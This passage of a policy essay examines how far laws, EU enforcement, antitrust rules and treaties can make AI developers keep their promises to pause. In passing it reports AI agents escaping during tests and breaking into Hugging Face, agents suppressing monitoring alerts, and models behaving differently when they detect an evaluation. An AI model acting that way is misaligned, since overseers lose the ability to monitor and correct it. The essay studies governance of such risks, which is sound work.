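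The FTC would also have to show that the promise mattered to consumers, and few people choose a chatbot because of its maker's rules on training. Investors may have a better claim. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, and shareholders who lose money because a company knowingly misstated its safeguards can sue under securities law without waiting for a regulator.

### California's law on published frameworks

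SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, directly addresses frameworks. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes most of the law's duties. The full set of duties applies to a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

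1. The company publishes a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, sets thresholds and applies safeguards. It must review the framework every year.
2. Before releasing a new model, it publishes a report on the model's abilities, limits and safety assessments.
3. It regularly sends the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from its own internal use of its models, normally every three months.
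4. It reports critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
5. If it does not follow its own framework, the attorney general can sue.

The last step gives a company's own words legal force, but SB 53 lets the company decide what to promise. A developer breaks the law if it promises to pause at a certain threshold and then carries on, but not if it promised only to "consider" pausing. The company can also change its framework whenever it likes, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. It can therefore withdraw from a promise more easily than a state can withdraw from most arms control treaties, because SB 53 requires no advance notice.

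The reporting duty also covers fewer incidents than it appears to. A loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident if it causes death or injury, but the Hugging Face attack is not known to have hurt anyone. The attack would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

In an early dispute over SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) lists choices California still has to make as it applies the law, including how detailed frameworks should be.

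Even a clear breach might not cost a company much. The maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which a company with yearly revenue of $20 billion earns in less than half an hour. Publicity, discovery of internal documents and the risk of further lawsuits would probably worry it more than the fine.

SB 53 does not require developers to hire outside auditors. The legislature passed an earlier bill that did, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, predicts that audits could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). The same article describes a December 2025 executive order in which President Trump discouraged state regulation of AI. The order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress could override one.

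### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes much the same approach. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's. Lawmakers gave up the most demanding rule to get agreement on the rest, as often happens with treaties.

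Illinois has added a requirement for outside audits to a law on frameworks and incident reports. The Gujarat experiment suggests that the audits' effect will depend heavily on who chooses and pays the auditors. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three state laws, argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a fair reason to keep technical thresholds out of a statute, but it does not explain why a developer should be free to weaken its own threshold without notice.

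### The European Union's rules

The EU AI Act applies regardless of what a developer has promised. Article 55 requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Meta refused to sign the voluntary code of practice in 2025 but has the same duties as the companies that signed. Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office expects a company either to sign the code or to comply another way.

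The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It normally starts by asking a company for documents and explanations, and can fine the company for a false or misleading answer. If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can test the model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission can then require the company to reduce the risk or, if necessary, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Of all the powers in these laws, this one comes closest to making a company hold back a model.

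The AI Office sent its first requests in late August. Some concerned the safety of advanced models, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins. It received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies.

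The two companies may argue that the law does not apply. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and the break-ins happened during tests. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model gets out and affects the European market. Bloomberg's sources suggest another argument, that the incidents show a failure to assess risk during internal research.

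The outcome matters for promises to pause because many of them concern training and internal use rather than sale. If the companies win, the Commission may have no power over a dangerous model until its developer wants to sell it or the model escapes. California's law covers internal use more clearly, but its penalties are much smaller than Europe's, which could reach $600 million for a company with yearly revenue of $20 billion.

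### Would companies promise less?

A company that can be fined for breaking a promise has a reason to make a weaker one. Its lawyers will replace "we will stop" with "we may consider stopping", or remove the sentence. Laws against deception have the same effect, since they punish false statements but usually not silence. They can also discourage companies from being open about problems. Bonta's complaint against OpenAI, for example, cites the company's own disclosure that some of its agents had suppressed monitoring alerts.

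The evidence that this has happened to frontier safety frameworks is mixed. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and the law took effect in January 2026. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February. The timing fits, but Anthropic blamed competition and the lack of effective regulation. It also had a separate document for California's requirements by then, so its lawyers may not have regarded the old promise as enforceable under SB 53.

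Other developers had loosened their frameworks before California passed the law. In February 2025, Google DeepMind made its safeguards conditional on what competitors did, and OpenAI added a similar clause that April. The law can't have caused those changes by making frameworks enforceable, though the companies could have expected a law like it.

The separate documents that OpenAI and Anthropic keep for regulators are better evidence of caution. They limit what an attorney general can enforce under SB 53, although a company that publicly misdescribes its voluntary policy could still face a deception claim. Keeping the documents separate may also help preserve a company's broader promises, which it might abandon if they all automatically became legal duties.

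A fair test would compare the wording of frameworks before and after SB 53, for developers the law covers and for similar ones it does not. That is hardly possible, because the law covers nearly all the leading American developers and all of them faced the same competition.

Lawmakers can reduce companies' incentive to promise less. SB 53 already requires large developers to publish a framework, and a stricter version could specify what a threshold must contain. It could also delay any weakening of a framework by several months, so that a company could not relax a rule just before a new model broke it. The EU goes further by requiring developers to control the risks whatever they promise, so a developer that publishes a vague framework there still has to convince the Commission that it is doing so.

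### Why developers can't simply sign a contract

If competition is what stops AI developers from pausing, the leading ones could in theory sign a contract with one another. Each would agree not to train models above a certain level until it had adequate safeguards, and to pay heavy damages if it broke the agreement. Each would then know that the others had accepted the same restraint.

Competition law is an obstacle to a contract between developers. Agreements between competitors to limit production or delay products are among the main things American antitrust law forbids, and people harmed by one can sue for three times their losses. European law has a similar ban and makes such agreements void. The developers' contract might therefore expose them to lawsuits without giving any of them a right to enforce it.

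Competitors cannot rely on good intentions to defend an agreement among themselves. The US Supreme Court rejected a comparable argument in 1978, after a society of engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that competitors cannot justify such an agreement by claiming that competition itself is dangerous.

Regulators also have reason to distrust joint promises about safety. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American car makers of using their cooperation on pollution controls to delay those controls. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI developers that agreed on a minimum safeguard might likewise agree, openly or not, not to exceed it.

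Narrower cooperation carries less antitrust risk. Competitors can generally develop common tests, fund research or share information about security flaws, as long as they do not use this cooperation to coordinate prices or releases. A joint promise to pause is harder to defend because its purpose is to slow down the companies that make it.

A developer could also make its promise to someone who is not a competitor. A government department could buy AI services only on condition that the supplier follows its own framework, and a lender or insurer could demand the same. In October 2025, while the attorneys general of California and Delaware were reviewing OpenAI's restructuring, the company gave them written commitments, including a board safety committee with power to halt a release. These arrangements raise fewer antitrust problems than promises between competitors. But the other party can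 waive the condition, and a developer that pauses to honor its contract may still lose customers to one without such a contract.

A government has several ways to make joint restraint lawful. The US Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it does not intend to challenge a plan, although this does not stop private plaintiffs from suing. Congress can exempt such plans from antitrust law. The Defense Production Act of 1950 allowed the president to sponsor voluntary agreements that gave participating companies a defence against antitrust claims, and the government used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of protective equipment during the pandemic. An exemption for AI would need narrow terms and public supervision, or it could protect an ordinary cartel.

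The simplest solution is for the government to impose the restraint by law. Developers may lawfully lobby together for a rule that binds them all, and once it passes they no longer need an agreement with each other. A statute would also bind companies that refuse to sign an agreement, whereas an antitrust exemption would cover only those willing to join. An American exemption also would not protect them from European competition law.

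## What would a treaty on frontier AI add to developers' own commitments?

An American law could restrain Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at the same time, but it would leave DeepSeek and Alibaba unrestrained. This is the main argument for a treaty. The United States could agree to restrain its developers if China restrained its own, which no company can arrange through its own policy.

Governments can influence foreign developers without a treaty. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that sells in Europe, and American export controls limit the chips that Chinese developers can buy. But these measures work only on companies that need European customers or American chips, and they don't oblige China to restrain anyone.

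### From a treaty to a data centre

A treaty would reach a developer only through its government, in four steps:

1. Governments agree on a rule, and each consents to it under its own constitution.
2. Each government passes a law that binds its developers, or uses powers it already has.
3. A regulator finds out what the developers are doing.
4. The government punishes a developer that breaks the rule, even if the company is a national champion.

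Under the general law of state responsibility, a government is not usually responsible for the conduct of a private company that it neither directed nor controlled. If an American developer trained a model that the treaty prohibited, the United States would be in breach only if it had failed in a duty of its own. That duty could be a guarantee that nobody would train such a model, in which case any violation would put the government in breach. If the treaty required only reasonable measures to prevent the training, a government that took them would be in compliance even if a developer trained the model anyway.

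In the United States, the first two steps are obvious weak points. A formal treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, and new penalties for developers would also need an act of Congress. Congress took fifteen years to pass such an act for the Biological Weapons Convention. A president can sometimes move faster. Andrea Miotti, who campaigns for a ban on superintelligence (AI vastly more capable than people), wrote in Persuasion in June 2026 that the Trump administration had used export controls to bar foreigners from two Anthropic models, which forced the company to disable both. But export controls restrict who may have access to a technology, so they would be an awkward way to stop an American company from training a model at home.

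Neither country is ready for the third step. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the American system for evaluating models, which began with an executive order in June 2026, as voluntary, contested and incomplete. It lists eight Chinese ministries, agencies and services with a stake in the subject, none of which clearly has the power to evaluate frontier risks. China does have more practice at regulating AI in general. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that China already requires companies to register and test their models.

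American sceptics worry most about the fourth step. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat. They say its leaders know that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. The Soviet germ-weapons programme shows that such cheating can happen, but their argument is against a treaty without verification. Other critics of China also describe its motives differently. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations, for example, describes Beijing as distrustful of arms control, partly because it thinks such talks weakened the Soviet Union.

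### The Council of Europe's convention

One AI treaty already exists. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law* for signature in September 2024. Signatories include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Canada and Japan. The convention takes effect three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. A year after opening for signature, it did not yet have enough ratifications.

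Its parties must make sure that AI use respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must identify and reduce risks, give people a way to challenge harmful decisions, set up oversight bodies and report on their actions. They must also assess whether certain uses need a moratorium or ban, but they don't have to impose one.

The convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, each government can either apply the convention's rules or take "other appropriate measures" that fit the convention's purpose. The text does not clearly prevent a government from relying largely on voluntary commitments.

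The convention also has exemptions that matter for frontier models. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Most promises to pause concern that stage. A developer could train a model far past the threshold at which it promised to pause without its government breaching the convention, so on this point the convention adds almost nothing to the developer's promise. It may add more where governments use AI to decide on benefits or policing.

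### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, have agreed only on statements and talks. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* says that in November 2023 the United States reportedly wanted China to promise to keep autonomous systems out of nuclear command, but China would not yet commit. A year later Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

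The United States had already adopted that policy for its own weapons in 2022, and no government is known to want a machine to make this decision. The 2024 statement is non-binding and has no means of checking compliance. Writing it into a treaty would not fix its main weakness, that it covers only the final decision. As War on the Rocks (2026) points out, AI could still distort the early warnings and advice that leaders rely on. A president could launch missiles because of a machine's false alarm without violating the statement.

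Broader talks on AI resumed in 2026. In its account of the September meeting between Trump and Xi in Washington, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with an exchange by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. China's account, as quoted in War on the Rocks, was vaguer. In it, China said the two sides could continue talking about AI, discuss its dangers and advantages, and act together against abuse, and that AI "must be kept under human control".

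On 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But a week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

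AI came up again when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day of their nuclear declaration with Putin. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported a broader and looser remark by Xi that the countries should work together to keep AI under human control (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Trump said that both leaders wanted at least minimal safeguards but had not gone into definitions (*Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*). By 28 November neither government had explained how the military understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*,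 2026).

None of this restrains a developer, though the incident channel could still be useful. If OpenAI's escaped agents had broken into a Chinese company in July instead of Hugging Face, a quick call from Washington might have kept Beijing from mistaking the break-in for an American government attack. But Washington would have had to admit that an American company had lost control of a model, and governments have most reason to stay silent when that happens.

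### How much is China's restraint worth?

The value of a treaty depends on how close foreign competitors are. *America First*, a newsletter article, raises the possibility that the United States could slow AI development alone because no other country can produce a frontier model. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75 percent, China's at 15 percent and the European Union's at about 5 percent.

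Suppose American developers are nine months ahead and Chinese developers continue at their current pace. A six-month American pause would cut the lead to three months, and a twelve-month pause would put the United States three months behind. A short pause may therefore need only an American law, while a long one would need China's cooperation or much tighter control over its access to chips. Nobody knows how large the lead really is, and developers have an incentive to describe their rivals as close.

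The United States and China would probably both have to join, because together they account for about 90 percent of current capacity, according to the figures from The Korea Times. Developers might respond to a treaty by building data centres elsewhere, so the parties would probably have to control chip exports to countries that stayed out.

### A verified halt

The most demanding proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation. In its *Summary* of the proposal, MIRI says it expects that superintelligence built with present methods would most likely lead to catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, 2026) describes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would limit the number of computing operations in a training run, track AI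 chips and check what their owners use them for. They would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using today's models.

The draft caps training at 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law on frontier developers. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a similar text on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by two MIRI researchers, calls many of its numbers guesses. It suggests leaving such details out of the treaty, as governments did with the inspection rules under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

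The proposal would remove the reason developers give for breaking their promises. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause because its competitors might continue, and under the proposal they could not. A government need not accept MIRI's whole forecast to see value in this. Christiano, who led safety work at the US government's main AI agency until 2026, argued in November 2026 that developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and risk management to stop later if they must.

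Critics answer that treaties do not stop determined states. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the NPT, and that American power did more than the treaty to limit their spread. The count is weaker evidence against the treaty than it seems, because India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and Israel probably had a bomb before the treaty took effect in 1970. North Korea is the only country known to have built one after joining, and it announced its withdrawal before its first test. The argument about American power is stronger, because allies such as Japan could give up nuclear weapons only when the United States promised to defend them, and nobody has proposed a comparable guarantee for a country that gives up advanced AI.

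Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist and that new training methods could make it less effective. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a co-author cites the NPT, the bans on biological and chemical weapons and the Montreal Protocol as partial precedents, and warns listeners not to think of the plan as normal.

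Less sweeping proposals would regulate frontier development without halting it. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain the development and release of frontier models in ways outsiders can verify and audit. The Korea Times article proposes starting with pledges between laboratories, then adding binding rules and an international enforcement body. This would let governments test their methods early, but companies would have no binding protection against foreign rivals until those rules took effect.

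### Punishing those who defect

Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, suggests a step that needs no inspectors. Governments and companies would publicly agree that anyone who breaks an accepted limit on AI should lose more than they gained by it. Under this proposal, a future superintelligence would impose the penalty, having learned of the agreement from its training data.

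He argues that a developer breaks the limit because it hopes to control a superintelligence that shares human values. But a system with such values would understand treachery and might refuse to reward its makers, or even punish them. If the system did not share human values, building it would be disastrous for its makers anyway. In either case, the developer should expect to gain less from cheating. The argument also applies to a developer that never signed the agreement but fears that its own system would take it seriously.

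The argument is weakest for a system that simply obeys its owners. Manheim thinks nobody could trust such a system, but a government or company in a race may well believe that it can. A developer may also be convinced that its rivals cheated first, and expect its system to agree. The agreement contains no limits, so someone still has to negotiate them. Manheim accepts that the agreement would not be enough for safety and claims only that it would change incentives marginally. That effect would come from wide public support, so a joint pledge would work about as well as a treaty.

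### Waiting for a crisis

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers who run the security firm Gladstone AI, interviewed leading arms-control negotiators and concluded that a treaty between the United States and China is unlikely unless something changes. In an interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira, Jeremie Harris called a treaty a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it. He also said that nobody yet has the technology to confirm with confidence that China has stopped. The brothers expect Trump and Xi to negotiate directly with each other after a fatal AI accident, and want the United States to have ready by then ways to enforce a deal.

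History gives this view some support. The Council on Foreign Relations article notes that American–Soviet nuclear talks produced nothing of substance until the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Within nine months of the crisis, the two countries agreed on a hotline and the partial test ban.

The Senate is a smaller obstacle than Harris suggests, because a president can bypass it, as Barack Obama did for the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. However, the next president can then leave the deal just as easily. Hostility between the United States and China does not rule out a deal either, since Nonzero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* reports that even some hawkish analysts cite the agreements with the Soviet Union as a model.

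The lack of verification technology is the harder problem, and a crisis would leave little time to solve it. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues therefore want the United States to develop that technology now, although they are unsure whether the benefits of slowing AI outweigh the drawbacks. Their advice makes sense on most views of the risk, because verification research would be useful in a deal and little would be wasted without one.

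### Hotlines before limits

A final group would set limits aside for now and begin with confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to share information and avoid misunderstandings. War on the Rocks questions whether the great powers want new arms control and says AI makes cheating hard to detect. A hotline is a confidence-building measure that requires neither trust nor inspectors. The United States used its hotline to Moscow during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973, and again in 2016 to warn Putin about interference in the American election.

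ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, recommends starting with one or two narrow subjects. It reports that former negotiators expect far less from China than the AI safety community does. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talks and voluntary norms but urges the United States to avoid binding commitments "at all costs", because the country might then restrain itself while China did not.

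States can easily abandon such measures, as Russia did in 2023 when it stopped sharing data about its armed forces under a European agreement. The Cold War record is also weaker evidence for voluntary measures than it seems, because the 1963 hotline and the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, which War on the Rocks cites as models, were formal agreements between governments. A hotline also would not relieve the pressure that led Anthropic to drop its promise, since developers could keep racing even if their governments promptly warned each other about every accident.

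### What could inspectors check?

Large training runs resemble uranium enrichment in one helpful way, because for now they take place at a limited number of very large sites. The table lists what an agreement could cover.

| Subject of the limit | What outsiders could check | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Factory output, exports, and a register of chips with spot checks | Smuggled chips, old stock and secret factories |
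| Data centres | Buildings, power supply and cooling, partly by satellite | Smaller sites, and what the computers are doing |
| Large training runs | Computing records, equipment and interviews with staff | Runs at undeclared sites, or split into smaller parts |
| Evaluations | Whether the agreed tests took place, and whether outsiders get the same results | Abilities the tests did not bring out, or a stronger model kept back |
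| Research into better methods | Publications, hiring and large experiments | Ideas that a small team tests on permitted chips |

Satellites and intelligence agencies can provide some of this information without anyone's consent, so they could help verify a pledge as well as a treaty. The rest requires access to laboratories and data centres. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors work alongside staff there, question them and examine the hardware, and argues that this would make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide. That is plausible at a declared site, but Harris's doubts concern a country that the United States does not trust, where the most worrying site would be an undeclared one.

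Limits on computing power are easier to check than limits on capability, but they go out of date. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take an eighth as many in two years. A treaty with a fixed limit would then allow the model it was meant to prevent. The parties could lower the limit regularly, but inspectors would then have to watch many more sites.

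Evaluations measure capability directly, but a low score may mean only that the testers did not try hard enough, or that the model behaved differently because it detected the test. A government could also show inspectors a weaker version of the model. Inspectors with full access would find more, but they would also learn trade secrets and perhaps military ones. METR's access to Anthropic, which excludes the design of its models, is a small trial of partial access as a compromise. It would be much harder for two rival governments to accept that compromise than for a company and an evaluator it had invited in.

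### One promise in four legal forms

Suppose a developer promises not to train any model that could replace most of its researchers until it can protect the model from theft and keep it under control. The promise could take four forms.

| | Company policy | Domestic law | Bare treaty | Verified treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must hold back | One developer | Every developer in one country | Developers in all member states, through national laws | Same as under the bare treaty |
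| Who judges whether a model crosses the line | The developer | A national regulator or court | Each government, for its own developers | Each government, with inspectors who can repeat the tests |
| How a breach comes to light | Leaks and the developer's own reports | The regulator's powers and whistleblowers | The same, plus foreign intelligence | The same, plus chip records and inspections |
| How the promise ends | The developer rewrites it | The legislature changes the law | The state gives notice and then changes its law | The same, while inspectors remain until the notice expires |

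Invented numbers can show what each form might add. Each year an American developer could gain by crossing the line. If it gives up its promise, it loses 10 if the promise is only company policy and 80 if it is in a well-enforced law. If its main Chinese rival holds back, any gain between 0 and 100 is equally likely. If the rival carries on, falling behind hurts more, so the gain is between 50 and 150. Assume that the rival never holds back without a treaty, but does so 30 percent of the time under a bare treaty and 90 percent under a verified one. Assume also that both treaties lead the United States to pass the same law.

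| Form of the promise | Yearly chance that it fails, close rival | Yearly chance that it fails, distant rival |
|---|---|---|
| Company policy | 100% | 90% |
| Domestic law | 70% | 20% |
| Bare treaty | 55% | 20% |
| Verified treaty | 25% | 20% |

If the rival is too far behind to matter, its conduct does not affect the gain. The law alone then produces the whole gain, and either treaty adds something only if Congress would not have passed the law without it. If the rival is close, the law alone is much less effective. The bare treaty improves on it by 15 percentage points, and the verified treaty by 45.

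Most of that improvement may have little to do with legal form. Without a treaty, two governments could still exchange public pledges, pass the same laws and admit the same inspectors. If such pledges made the rival hold back 80 percent of the time, the American promise would fail in 30 percent of years, and a treaty would lower that rate by only five percentage points. The true difference could be larger, because a later president could cancel a pledge overnight. It can't yet be measured, because no AI agreement of either kind exists.

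The example also assumes that the American developer knows what its rival is doing, which it may not under a bare treaty. If the rival cheated in secret, the developer would behave as though both were holding back, and it would break its own promise in only 20 percent of years. American compliance would look excellent while the dangerous model was being built in China. Dodge and Hochberg fear this outcome, and a stricter American law would make it worse.

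Notice periods for withdrawal might matter more for AI than for nuclear weapons, because a lead in AI may last only months, while nuclear weapons stay useful for decades. If a government had to wait a year after announcing its withdrawal, its rivals would have time to catch up or offer it a better deal. But the government could use that year to buy chips and build data centres, so the treaty would have to limit those as well as training.
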